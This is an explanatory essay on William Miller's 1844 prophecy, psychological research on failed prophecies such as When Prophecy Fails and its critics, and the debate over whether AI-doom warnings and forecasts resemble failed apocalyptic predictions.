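# The Millerites' Great Disappointment and the criticism of shifting AI-doom timelines

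## How William Miller's followers came to expect Christ on 22 October 1844

The Millerites were followers of William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher from Low Hampton, New York, who concluded from the Bible that Christ would return to earth in about 1843. After several revisions, many of them settled on 22 October 1844, and historians call the failure of that date the Great Disappointment. Critics now compare people who warn of AI catastrophe to the Millerites, accusing them of date-setting, which means announcing a particular day or year for a world-ending or world-changing event. These critics can confuse AI timelines with AI doom. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as a spread of probability over years. AI doom means human extinction or permanent loss of control caused by AI. A person can expect very capable AI within five years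 and still think doom unlikely, so a wrong forecast of AI's abilities isn't necessarily a wrong forecast of the end of the world. The Millerites, however, were predicting the date of the end itself.

### Miller's calculation

Miller recalled in *William Miller's Apology and Defence* (1845) that he had been a deist for about twelve years, believing in a creator but regarding the Bible as the work of "designing men". Service in the War of 1812 shook that view, and a religious crisis in 1816 ended it. A friend then challenged him with the arguments he had once made about the Bible's contradictions. Miller replied that, given time, he would harmonise all the apparent contradictions or stay a deist. He started at Genesis and read verse by verse with a concordance, an index to the words of the Bible, moving on only when a passage no longer troubled him. By 1818 he had a date for the Second Advent,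 Christ's return to earth in person.

Miller based his prediction mainly on Daniel 8:14, which says that the sanctuary will "be cleansed" after 2,300 days. He took the cleansing to mean the purification of God's people, and later of the earth, at Christ's return. Like many Protestant commentators, he read each day as a year. They pointed to verses such as Numbers 14:34, where God assigns the Israelites a year of punishment for each day their spies had spent in Canaan. To date Christ's return, Miller therefore needed to know when the 2,300 years had begun.

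He found the starting point in the next chapter, where an angel tells Daniel of "seventy weeks" (490 days, hence 490 years) running from a command to rebuild Jerusalem. Miller treated these as the first 490 of the 2,300 years. For the command he chose the decree of the Persian king Artaxerxes that sent the priest Ezra to Jerusalem, and the margin of his English Bible dated Ezra's journey to 457 BC. The same margin put the crucifixion in AD 33, which he took as the end of the seventy weeks. The sum, as *twenty three hundred day prophecy*, an article from the Seventh-day Adventist Encyclopaedia, sets it out, then came to the same year by two routes:

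- 2,300 − 457 = 1843
- 2,300 − 490 = 1,810, and 33 + 1,810 = 1843

Other prophecies seemed to point to the same year. Miller counted 2,520 years from 677 BC, when he believed the Jews had lost their independence, and 1,335 years from AD 508, when he thought papal supremacy had begun. Both periods ended in 1843, and he found the agreement irresistible. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who already has an end date can look for starting events that fit it, and the chronologers of the day disagreed about the dates. After the prediction failed, Miller wrote that he had chosen the earliest dates in a range of a few years, both because he thought them the best supported and because he wanted to be watching at the earliest time Christ might come.

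Other writers used the same method as Miller. The Adventist historian L. E. Froom, cited in the encyclopaedia article, counted about 35 writers between 1810 and 1844 who ended the 2,300 years in 1843 or 1844, and about 25 more who ended them in 1847. They expected different events, such as the fall of the papacy, the liberation of Palestine from Muslim rule or, in some cases, Christ's return. The Millerites differed from them in expecting the end of the world and of everyone's chance to be saved.

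The subtraction also contained a mistake. Historians' dating has no year zero, so AD 1 comes right after 1 BC. From the autumn of 457 BC, it is 456 years to the autumn of 1 BC, one more to the autumn of AD 1, and another 1,842 to the autumn of 1843, which makes 2,299. The full 2,300 years end in the autumn of 1844. The Millerites noticed this themselves during 1843, and Damsteegt, in *Foundations of the Seventh-day Adventist Message and Mission*, quotes the explanation their own paper printed. At first the correction changed few minds about when to expect Christ, but it gave the movement a reason to continue after 1843 ended.

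### From "about 1843" to a day in October

Miller kept his conclusion largely private for years while he worked through objections to it. In 1832 he published a series of articles in a Vermont newspaper. He began lecturing at about the same time, in August 1833 by his own memory, though his letters point to 1831. The title pages of his published lectures dated Christ's return to "about the year 1843", and he told audiences that the periods would end then "if there were no mistake in my calculation". By 1842, he recalled, some fellow preachers were naming the exact year with great confidence and scolding him "for putting in an IF".

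Miller wrote that in 1845, after the prediction had failed, when he had good reason to recall his earlier qualifications. A question-and-answer passage in *Memoirs Of William Miller*, a biography by his colleague Bliss, is firmer. It gives a plain yes to the question of whether 1843 is the year "fixed in the counsels of eternity".

The press had reported that Miller expected Christ on 23 April 1843. Partly to correct this, Miller announced in December 1842 that Christ would come sometime between 21 March 1843 and 21 March 1844, which he took to be the Jewish year. He named no day within that period, but Damsteegt's account of 1843 records a series of dates that his followers chose. Some looked to 10 or 15 February, forty-five years after French troops took Rome and abolished the papal government. Others chose 3 April or 14 April, competing dates for the anniversary of the crucifixion. Sylvester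 Bliss, who later wrote Miller's biography, argued for a date by 23 May. In a letter that May, Miller suggested that Christ was unlikely to come before autumn, since the festivals of the seventh Jewish month seemed to prefigure the Second Advent. The movement's papers warned against fixing on a day but continued to print articles that did.

When 21 March 1844 passed, "many walked no more with us", as Miller put it. Those who stayed could still hope for a few more weeks by following a different Jewish calendar. Rabbinical Jews began the year at the new moon nearest the spring equinox, but the Karaites, a small Jewish group who held to the letter of the Mosaic law, waited for the barley harvest in Judea and so began a month later. On the Karaite reckoning, the year 1843 ended with the new moon of 17 April 1844. The leading Millerite papers already favoured this calendar, although most believers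 had expected Christ in March. When April also passed, the Boston minister Joshua Himes, Miller's chief publicist, conceded in print that the Millerites had been wrong about the precise time. Miller also confessed his error and added that the day was still near, "even at the door".

The months that followed became known as the "tarrying time", after the parable of the ten virgins in Matthew 25, in which a bridegroom is late for his wedding and the women waiting for him fall asleep until a cry at midnight wakes them. Preaching lost much of its force that summer. Then an argument that had been in print since February, but had attracted little notice, revived it.

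The date came from Samuel Snow, a former sceptic whom Miller's writings had helped to convert. In a letter to the *Midnight Cry*, a Millerite paper in New York, he used the corrected arithmetic to move the end to the autumn of 1844, and he then settled on 22 October. Froom's *The Prophetic Faith of Our Fathers, vol. 4*, describes him preaching this date in Boston, and then in three talks at a camp meeting, an outdoor revival lasting several days, at Exeter, New Hampshire, on 12–17 August. Within a week his argument was on sale as a four-page paper at fifty cents a hundred.

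In *Behold, the Bridegroom Cometh; Go Ye Out to Meet Him* (1844), Snow first addressed the obvious objection that, according to Mark, no man knows the day or the hour. He argued that "know" here meant "make known", so that only God the Father could announce the time, and that God had done so in the Old Testament.

Snow took the year from Miller's calculation and tied it to a season. He reasoned that Ezra, who reached Jerusalem in the fifth month of 457 BC, needed some time to appoint magistrates and restore the Jewish state, so building must have begun in the autumn. Counting 2,300 years from then gave the autumn of 1844. No verse Snow cited dates the start of the building. He also moved the crucifixion from AD 33 to the spring of AD 31 and placed it in the middle of the last of the seventy weeks, which then ended in the autumn of AD 34. Miller had taken his confidence partly from a crucifixion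 in AD 33, exactly 490 years after the decree, but Snow's dates still fitted together without that date.

To find the day, Snow turned to the festivals in the law of Moses, which he read as "types", or advance pictures, of what Christ would do. In his reading, the spring festivals had come true on their own dates. Christ died on the day of the Passover lamb, rose on the day when the priest offered the first sheaf of the harvest, and sent the Holy Spirit at Pentecost. The autumn festivals, including the Day of Atonement, had not yet come true. On that day, the tenth of the seventh month, the high priest went into the innermost room of the sanctuary and came out again to bless the waiting people. Snow reasoned that God would keep to the festival's date again and that Christ would leave heaven on that day. He wrote that Christ "will certainly come". The paper gives only the Jewish date, which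 fell on 22 October 1844 on the Karaite calendar but in September on the calendar most Jews used.

Miller had suggested the seventh month himself a year earlier, but he thought it only a "probable time" and later complained that people had made belief in "mere inferential evidence" a test of salvation. He had less to do with 22 October, the last and most exact of the dates, than with any of the others, and he joined the new movement only two or three weeks before the day. One of his reasons for joining was that the belief had already spread so far, which he took as a sign that God was behind it. Most of the leading preachers had held back until late September or early October.

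### How many believed, and what they did

Before 1840 Miller was a travelling lecturer known mainly in Vermont, upstate New York and nearby Canada. Himes brought him a wider audience. He heard Miller speak in November 1839, brought him to Boston, and within months had started a newspaper, *Signs of the Times*, with no subscribers. Miller credited him with doing more for the cause than "any other ten men". At least 48 Millerite periodicals appeared before October 1844, many of them published only briefly to accompany a preaching campaign in a new district. In May 1844 Himes put the total circulation of the movement's publications at five million copies. Miller estimated that he had given about four thousand lectures in about five hundred towns.

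No one kept a membership roll, and for most of the period there was no separate church to join, because Miller told his converts to stay in whatever church suited them. He estimated that there were "some fifty thousand believers" in nearly a thousand places. American Heritage, in a popular account, puts the number "in the hundreds of thousands". The two figures need not conflict if the larger one includes people who read the papers, went to the tent meetings and half believed. Miller's figure is a rough guess by a man with a stake in the movement, but it is the better one for committed believers because he was estimating Advent congregations.

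From the autumn of 1843, some preachers called the existing churches "Babylon" and urged Adventists to leave them. Miller thought this a perversion of scripture, but most Adventists left their congregations or were expelled. Many also gave up possessions as 22 October 1844 approached, though nobody counted how many. Miller insisted that he had never taught anyone to neglect the ordinary duties of life, and that those who did so had "departed from my counsels". *Last Day Tokens*, a later Adventist book, quotes a letter by the preacher George Storrs from the *Midnight Cry* of 3 October to show how the new preaching affected people.

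Christ did not return on Tuesday, 22 October. Henry Emmons, one of the believers, waited through that day and the next morning, then grew so faint that someone had to help him upstairs, where he lay for two days "sick with disappointment". Outsiders were often cruel to the Millerites. Arsonists burned a Millerite church in Ithaca, New York, and a mob with clubs and knives attacked a congregation in Illinois. In Toronto, people tarred and feathered a group of believers. Children called after believers in the street, asking whether they had a ticket to go up.

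Miller reported that last taunt in a letter to Himes on 18 November, in which he also complained of preachers who repeated "scandalous and false reports" about ascension robes, the white gowns in which believers had supposedly waited on hilltops and rooftops to rise into the air. So within four weeks of the event, the story was circulating and Miller was denying it. Francis D. Nichol looked for evidence of the robes for *The Midnight Cry* (1944) and concluded that they were a legend. Nichol was a Seventh-day Adventist defending his church's forebears, but later historians have largely accepted his conclusion about the robes.

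There is somewhat more evidence for the story that Millerite excitement filled the asylums. Ronald and Janet Numbers studied asylum records for a chapter in *The Disappointed* (1987), a collection that Ronald Numbers edited with Jonathan Butler, and found that doctors did admit patients with Millerism recorded as the cause. These entries record what a physician or a family blamed, in a period when "religious excitement" was an ordinary diagnosis. They cannot show that the preaching drove a healthy person mad, and they do not support the claim that the whole movement was insane. In *Thunder and Trumpets* (1985), David Rowe found that the Millerites of upstate New York were much like their evangelical neighbours.

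By 7 November a Millerite paper in Rochester was describing followers whose "faith is dying". Some went back to their former churches. Hundreds joined the Shakers, a celibate communal sect that believed Christ had already returned as its founder, Ann Lee. Others recalculated the date and named April, July and then October 1845.

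## How believers explained the failure, and what psychologists concluded

### What the Millerites kept and what they gave up

Setting another date was the simplest response to the failure of 22 October, since believers could do it without changing the rest of Miller's teaching. But fewer believers accepted each new date than had accepted the one before, as Melton (1985) noted in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, a study of how religious groups cope with failed predictions. The people who gathered around one later date, 1854, went on to form the Advent Christian Church, which stopped naming years but continued to expect Christ's return.

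Most of the leading preachers gave up dates sooner. At the end of April 1845, Miller, Himes and about sixty others met at Albany, New York, and agreed on a statement of belief. It said that Christ would return in person and soon, but named no year. Some Adventists objected to any written creed because they thought it was a mark of "Babylon". Miller replied that he was never afraid to put his name to what he believed.

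In his *Apology and Defence*, published that August, Miller wrote, "That I have been mistaken in the time, I freely confess." He sharply criticized Adventists who now held that the October prediction had come true. They had all expected Christ in person, he wrote, and "to contend that we were not mistaken, is dishonest".

Miller confessed his error but blamed it on the chronology. He still thought his reading of the prophecies was sound and expected Christ to come within "a few years". To support this, he listed his critics' concessions. Several granted that the 2,300 days were years, one granted that they ran to the resurrection and judgment, and others agreed with him about which empires Daniel meant. Miller concluded that each of his points had the support of at least one opponent. But his prediction required all the points to be true, and he named no opponent who accepted them all. He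 did not regret preaching a date, and wrote that he would have felt worse if he had believed people were in danger and kept quiet.

Hiram Edson, an Adventist leader in Port Gibson, New York, still believed the date was right but decided that a different event had taken place. In Melton's account, his congregation waited in his barn until midnight on 22 October. After some of them went home at dawn, Edson prayed with the rest and set out to encourage other believers in the district. On the way he thought again about Snow's comparison of Christ with the high priest. He decided that Christ had "entered on that day the second apartment of that sanctuary" in heaven, rather than coming out of it, and had work to do there before returning to earth. On this view, Miller had counted correctly, and his only mistake was thinking that the sanctuary in Daniel's prophecy was on earth.

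O. R. L. Crosier, who worked with Edson, argued for Edson's reading at length from Leviticus and Hebrews in an Adventist paper in February 1846. Crosier later abandoned the idea, but Joseph Bates and James and Ellen White combined it with Saturday worship, and their followers organised the Seventh-day Adventist Church in 1863. Edson's reading had some basis in the text, because Hebrews describes a sanctuary in heaven, but it also moved the event where nobody could check whether it had happened.

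Some believers held that Christ had already come in spirit, into the hearts of the faithful. Others drew on the parable of the ten virgins to teach that Christ had come as the Bridegroom and that the door of mercy had closed, so no more sinners could be saved. Miller had "no confidence" in these theories, though for a time after October he too had supposed that the work of warning the world might be finished. The early Sabbath-keeping Adventists also believed in the closed door, and until about 1851 they made little effort to convert outsiders, since believers who think the door is shut have no reason to recruit. This fits poorly with the best-known psychological theory of failed prophecy, which holds that believers often try harder to win converts after a prophecy fails.

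### The theory and the flood of 1954

Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, social psychologists at the University of Minnesota, set out that theory in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). It rests on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with known facts, which people try to reduce. Someone who has given up a job or a house for a prediction cannot easily drop it, and cannot deny that the day has passed. What remains is to find more support for the belief, and each new convert seems to supply some. The three psychologists therefore expected believers to recruit harder after disconfirmation, the moment when a predicted event plainly fails to happen. Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins (1983), in *When the Bombs Drop*, list the five conditions the theory requires:

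1. People hold the belief with deep conviction, and it affects what they do.
2. They have made commitments that they cannot easily undo.
3. The prediction is specific enough for events to refute it.
4. Undeniable evidence shows that the event did not happen.
5. The believers have support from one another.

The psychologists found a group to test this on through a Chicago newspaper. Dorothy Martin, a housewife in the suburb of Oak Park, believed that beings from other planets sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. They had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would collect her followers the day before. Her chief supporters were Charles Laughead, a physician at Michigan State University, and his wife Lillian. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group and pretended to believe. Discover puts the real membership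 at perhaps ten committed people and twenty or so sympathisers.

According to the book, the group briefly sought publicity in August and September and then turned secretive. On the night of 20 December its members waited at Martin's house while one pick-up time after another passed. Early the next morning Martin wrote down a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Members who had been turning reporters away now contacted the press themselves and announced that they would sing carols outdoors on Christmas Eve. Festinger and his colleagues took this as the rise in recruiting they had predicted.

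### The Millerites as the book's example

The book also applied the theory to historical movements, including the Millerites, and cited their zeal after the failures of 1843 and early 1844. The zeal was real. Miller wrote on 11 October 1844 that he had never seen such faith among his brethren. But the timing fits the theory poorly, because the movement flagged after the spring failures and revived only in August, with Snow's new date. A new, exact deadline explains the excitement at least as well as discomfort over the earlier failures does.

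October 1844 is the better test because the Millerites had set an exact day and given up more for it, so they met the five conditions more fully than before. The theory predicts that recruiting would have surged that winter. Instead the movement split, and some of those who kept the faith decided that there was nobody left to save. Festinger and his colleagues acknowledged the collapse, writing in a passage that Melton quotes that by the spring of 1845 the movement "had virtually disappeared", and they accepted that belief has a breaking point. But they gave no way to tell in advance where that point lies, so the theory fits a collapse as well as it fits a burst of recruiting.

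### What the observers' notes record

The evidence from Martin's group is also in doubt. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) relied mainly on a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers, which contains the observers' own notes. Kelly compared these with the book and with magazines of the time.

The notes and magazines show that the group was recruiting well before the flood was due. *When Prophecy Fails* says that apparently none of the fifty or more people who received Laughead's August announcement had published it, but it appeared in the September issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*, and a sequel followed in October. Martin told observers that until the cataclysm her job was "to gather in the recruits". On 18 December Riecken himself noted "a great deal of proselytizing".

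The note of 18 December is weaker evidence than the rest because the saucers had already failed to arrive once, so the book could count that day's activity as a response to failure. Kelly answers this objection by comparing two visitors. A salesman of cemetery plots called on Martin in early December, before any of the December pick-ups had failed, and she and a follower spent over an hour teaching him. An Air Force sergeant who came on the 18th got an hour and a half. The book treats the salesman's visit as part of a quiet period and the sergeant's as an example of energetic recruiting. Nobody counted such conversations before and after the date, so neither the book nor Kelly can give a rate.

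The observers also influenced the events they were there to record. Members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry", and he told them he belonged to two of their spiritual brotherhoods. When no saucer came, he pressed them to admit it and mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation. He then went outside with Laughead and asked for help with his doubts. Laughead answered that he had given up nearly everything and "can't afford to doubt", which Riecken took as confirmation of the theory. Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts had gone. Festinger noted that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and started writing. She wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

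Elizabeth Williams, a paid observer in Michigan, won the Laugheads' trust with an invented dream in which a luminous man saved her from a flood. Martin took the arrival of Williams and another observer as independent confirmation of her own prophecy. By the night the prophecy failed, at least four paid observers and three psychologists had joined the group, which had perhaps ten committed members.

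Kelly concludes that Festinger and his colleagues misled their readers on purpose, and a story about a sealed box is strong evidence for this. In their book, a believer called Mark has charge of a box of Martin's papers and refuses to break its seal, even to get his own documents back. They presented this as belief surviving disconfirmation, but Riecken wrote in his notes that he had sealed the box himself and given it to one of the paid observers. Festinger's accounts of the group's faith also conflict. In 1956 he and his colleagues described 33 people attending meetings in Michigan, of whom eight were heavily committed and eighteen could hardly be called members. A year later, in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, he wrote of 25 to 30 people who "believed completely".

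Kelly is less convincing on what became of the belief. He says that Martin recanted, citing her statement to the editor of a flying-saucer magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Laughead suggested to the same editor that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". These remarks look less like a recantation than like Edson's solution, which replaced the predicted visible event with an invisible one. Kelly has better evidence that the believers stopped promoting the prophecy. Martin went on teaching for decades as Sister Thedra, and her followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, which contain no defence of the flood prediction or of the message that cancelled it.

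The group did break up, but its members were also under legal pressure. Martin left the Chicago area under threat of commitment to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting to keep their children. *When Prophecy Fails* attributes the movement's end to these troubles. Because the observers had been encouraging belief while the authorities were breaking up the group, the case is weak evidence of what a failed prophecy does on its own.

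### Other groups whose prophecies failed

In 1962, Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden reported the first attempt to repeat the finding. They studied a Pentecostal group, which they called the Church of the True Word, whose prophet expected a nuclear attack. As Balch and colleagues summarise the study, 135 members went into fallout shelters and 103 of them stayed underground for 42 days. They came out saying that God had been testing their faith and using them to warn an apathetic world. Reporters were waiting and the members had many chances to win converts, but they didn't try to. Hardyck and Braden, who interviewed members afterwards, suggested that this was because outsiders had not ridiculed the group much and because the members supported each other so well that they didn't need new believers to reassure them.

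Balch and colleagues were with the group they studied when its prediction failed. Leland Jensen, a chiropractor in Missoula, Montana, led a small sect that had broken away from the Baha'i faith, and announced that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980. Roughly 150 people in four states planned to take shelter. The researchers joined the group's activities with Jensen's permission about a month beforehand, waited with believers in three of the shelters, and interviewed 41 followers over the next six months. They judged that the sect met all five of Festinger's conditions. It had also recruited eagerly, with a teacher's manual and a club for practising public speaking.

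When the hour passed, the believers in the main shelter hardly mentioned it. Jensen moved the date to 7 May and then to 22 or 23 May, but few followers paid attention. He compared himself to Noah, who he said had also been wrong the first time. On 16 May he brought a box of his books to a meeting and told his followers to teach as they never had before, but nobody took a copy. Attendance fell from about 80 at the feast on the eve of the predicted war to 36 on 16 May and 11 on 27 September.

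The drop in attendance overstates the loss of faith, because some of the 80 were friends and relatives, and some believers later moved away. In Missoula only four people had stopped believing in Jensen after six months. Outside Montana almost everyone had, including the whole Arkansas group. Recruiting picked up again by 1982, mostly through newer members who had not been through the failure.

Balch and colleagues attributed the low morale to how the news reached people. The True Word shelters had an intercom, so the leaders could answer doubts at once, and everyone faced the press together. Jensen's followers were scattered, had no plan for keeping in touch, and did not meet again for more than two weeks. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of three groups, one of which was Martin's, where Riecken had helped produce the quick recovery. The other two differed greatly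 in morale, and neither recruited.

Studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses, who have predicted the end of the world several times, support the same conclusion. Kelly reports that Joseph Zygmunt in 1970 and Richard Singelenberg in 1989 both found that failed predictions hurt recruitment.

If a group did not recruit, a defender of the theory can always reply that it failed to meet one of the theory's conditions. *Difficulties in Replicating the Proselyting Effect in Doomsday Groups* criticizes the theory for allowing this reply. It argues that the conditions are so many and so loosely defined that no field study is likely to count against the hypothesis, which makes it "a prophecy which cannot fail".

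*Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009), by contrast, objects that scholars have reduced Festinger's work to its claim about recruiting. The objection has some merit, because cognitive dissonance is a general theory that psychologists have tested mostly in laboratories, and it does not depend on Martin's group. If believers can reduce their discomfort by reinterpreting the prophecy, Edson fits the theory well. But if reinterpretation, recruiting and withdrawal all count as ways of reducing discomfort, the theory predicts very little about what a particular group will do.

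### Reinterpretation and survival

There is much better evidence that believers respond to a failed prophecy by reinterpreting it than by recruiting. Melton argued that they usually decide the event did happen, but invisibly, which he called spiritualization. The English prophet Joanna Southcott announced in 1814, at 64, that she would bear a holy child, but she died that year without giving birth. George Turner, one of her followers, persuaded many of the others that the child had gone straight to heaven from the womb. He then predicted that the child would return in 1820. People could check this prediction, and he lost his standing when it failed.

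Melton went further and claimed that such tests "tend to strengthen, not destroy, religious groups". Lorne Dawson, reviewing the literature in 1999, was more careful but agreed that many groups survive. In a separate article, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly checked the cases behind both claims. Of the five groups Melton had cited as survivors, two had disintegrated at once, one had lost many of its members, and the fate of another was impossible to verify. Dawson had counted a Canadian group as a survivor although his own source said it was defunct. Both men had included Martin's group. Kelly argues more broadly that scholars find surviving groups more easily than dead ones, so a collection of known cases makes survival look more common than it is.

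The Millerite case can mislead in the same way. Melton wrote that most Millerites gradually accepted Edson's explanation, and he mocked Festinger's claim that the movement had vanished, pointing to its several million living heirs. Christianity Today describes most of Miller's followers as completely disillusioned and only "one small group" as holding that the sanctuary was in heaven. Membership figures favour the second account. Miller had estimated fifty thousand believers, but the Seventh-day Adventist Church had only about 3,500 members when it organised in 1863. It now has more than twenty million, almost all descended from or converted by people who joined after 1844 and had never waited for Christ on a particular day.

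## The argument that AI-risk warnings repeat failed prophecy, and the replies

Several critics argue that warnings about AI repeat the pattern of failed prophecy. They tend to take their examples from ancient messianic movements or from Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who in 1968 forecast mass famine, rather than from the Millerites. Some argue that AI warnings and earlier prophecies tell similarly structured stories, some that every earlier prediction of the end has failed, and others that particular people have predicted dates that proved wrong. A good reply to one of these arguments may not answer another.

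### The shape of the story

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in his 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI" that popular books on robotics had adopted the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, people who feel trapped in a flawed world expect it to give way to a better one, where they will have new bodies. His main examples, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, promised a paradise more than they warned of a catastrophe. They hoped people would one day move their minds into machines.

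In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) extends the comparison to people who warn of AI doom. Thelot divides apocalyptic stories into six stages: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, people lose their jobs during the trials, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) threatens everyone, and researchers rescue humanity by learning to control it. Thelot concludes that policymakers need not give the warnings much attention, because they mainly reveal very old fears.

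Thelot's six stages fit the Millerites much better than they fit people who warn about AI. In Thelot's scheme, the prophecy is that AI will free people from their mortal bodies, and the story ends in an age of abundance. Both ideas come from AI optimists. People who warn that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone are not promising that a faithful few will survive. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) is sceptical of technological doom in general, but it distinguishes modern fears from Christian movements for a similar reason: the Christians expected a permanent utopia, not destruction.

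Even a perfect match would not show that the warnings are false. Thelot's secular example of a rescue is a team of scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second. If astronomers did find an asteroid heading for Earth, their warning would have this shape too, and governments would still need to know its orbit. The resemblance does justify some care, because people pass on a familiar, dramatic story more readily than a dull one, which makes the number of believers weaker evidence that the story is true. It is therefore worth examining the arguments for AI doom, which Thelot describes but does not test.

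### Choosing the reference class

Another argument relies on the record of past predictions. *The AI messiah* (Briggs, 2022) compared concern about AI with religious predictions of apocalypse. In the discussion that followed, Briggs described his reference class (the past cases used to judge how likely a new one is) as claims that a godlike being will soon arrive and bring heaven to those who prepare correctly and ruin to those who don't. He thought such claims were rarely right, but said he was not trying to talk anyone out of worrying about AI.

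A user called taw had made a harsher version of the argument on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning where much of the early debate about AI risk took place. Taw classed belief in the Singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, and said such beliefs had a success rate of 0%. Taw was taking the "outside view", predicting from the results of similar past cases and ignoring the details of the new one.

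Experiments support the outside view for some kinds of prediction. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, described two in a reply to taw. In one, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In the other, Japanese students expected to hand in essays ten days early but handed them in one day early. They said they had also finished similar work one day early in the past.

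Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, accepted these results but denied that they supported taw's argument. He argued that a student's past essays help predict the next one because they are similar, but that a self-improving AI has no comparable set of past cases, so the forecast depends on which reference class one chooses. The economist Robin Hanson had compared AI with the arrival of farming and of industry, each of which made growth much faster. By his figures, the number of farmers doubled every 860 years and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15, and he extrapolated to a next stage that would double every week or two. Yudkowsky said he would put AI with the origin of life if he had to choose a class, but he called the whole exercise "reference class tennis".

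Hanson answered in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion with a single comparison, and Yudkowsky largely granted this. Hanson's more important objection was that Yudkowsky's own case depended on broad ideas such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", and Hanson wanted to know how well other people had predicted things with them. This is a fair demand, because a forecaster who rejects every comparison can rely only on his own reasoning, and Miller was convinced by his.

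The outside view suits the Millerite case under Yudkowsky's barrel test. By September 1844, Miller's followers had already drawn several dates from the same few prophecies, and every one had passed. The October date came from those prophecies too, so the earlier failures were a good reason to doubt it. Forecasts of AI's abilities come from a different barrel, because they rest largely on measurements of computing power and of what existing systems can do. The case for AI doom depends more on argument than on measurement, so Hanson's objection applies more strongly to it.

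Taw's figure of 0% also depends on what counts as a failure. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. Palladium treats this as a failed apocalypse because civilisation survived, although the war came, bombers destroyed cities, and by Palladium's own estimate about seven per cent of Europe's people died. Someone who dismissed Baldwin because the world never ends would have been right that civilisation would survive, but badly unprepared for the war. Palladium accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately from the trend.

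If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so no list of such predictions can include a success, whether extinction was likely or almost impossible. This selection effect weakens the argument from past failures but does not defeat it. The effect applies only to predictions that everyone will die. Survivors could have recorded the famines Ehrlich predicted, and they could record an AI that took control and left people alive. Survival can also be evidence even when a person could not have observed anything else. For example, a prisoner who lives through a firing squad has good reason to suspect that the soldiers missed on purpose.

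### Warnings that come early

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (2024), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues that an early warning of a real event will look wrong until the event happens. He imagines a doctor who warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient decides the doctor is a fraud. He then takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had never said that any particular dose would kill him, only that nobody knew it was safe.

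Alexander thinks critics are mistaken when they point out that campaigners who now want tests for bigger AI models once worried about smaller ones that proved harmless. He compares these critics to a patient who assumes a higher dose of a drug is safe because lower doses did no harm. He limits the argument to dangers that, like a drug's, grow until they are almost certain. It doesn't defend someone who warns before every American election that the Republicans will set up a dictatorship, because a dictatorship doesn't become more likely with each election. Listeners should trust that person less as the warnings fail, quickly if the person was nearly certain and slowly if the person gave only a small probability.

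Everyone agrees that any drug is toxic at some dose, but critics dispute whether there is a level of ability at which AI kills everyone or takes permanent control. Alexander claims that AI must become powerful eventually, and that it would be surprising if AI in 2500 still could not hack important systems or help terrorists. That is reasonable, but it concerns AI timelines and serious danger, and the claim that AI will cause doom needs a further argument.

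Miller could have defended himself in the same way. He was sure that Christ would return and that each year brought the day closer, so he could have regarded 1843 as an early warning of a real event. Alexander's argument therefore supports a warning only if there are separate grounds for expecting the event. It works better as a case for precaution. Testing a new model for dangerous abilities can be worthwhile even if the chance of finding any is small, and finding none does not mean the test was a mistake.

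### Missed dates

Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) makes the accusation more personal by comparing Yudkowsky with Ehrlich, whose book *The Population Bomb* predicted that hundreds of millions of people would soon starve. Ehrlich also said that the end would come "sometime in the next 15 years". Instead, the world's population more than doubled, and farming became productive enough to feed it. According to the essay, Ehrlich still believed at 90 that he had been wrong only about the dates. Miller had said much the same in 1845. The essay concludes that Yudkowsky will never admit he was wrong, however many years pass without doom.

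The comparison is right that false alarms can do harm. The essay connects the fear of overpopulation with forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China. Yudkowsky wants governments to track the chips that train AI and to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike, which would also do great harm if he is wrong. But Ehrlich was wrong about food, which has no bearing on whether people can control a superintelligence. The essay does give reasons to doubt Yudkowsky on that subject. It says that chess, his usual illustration of being outmatched, is a bounded game that a computer can practise millions of times, and that he ignores the possibility of diminishing returns to intelligence. The strength of these objections does not depend on Ehrlich's record.

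Yudkowsky's record of predicting dates is mixed. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, collected some of his early predictions in a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Until about 1999, when he was around twenty, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small institute would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably by about 2010. Both forecasts were wrong, but the one that predicted extinction was about nanotechnology, and the one about AI was hopeful.

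A few years later, Yudkowsky had turned against such forecasts. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), he wrote that anyone who tried to put a number on the date of AI's arrival was "just... plain... screwed". He has not kept to this strictly. Pessimists Archive quotes him as saying that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of "living to see kindergarten". Most of those children will start kindergarten in 2027 or 2028, but the remark is too vague for either outcome to clearly refute it.

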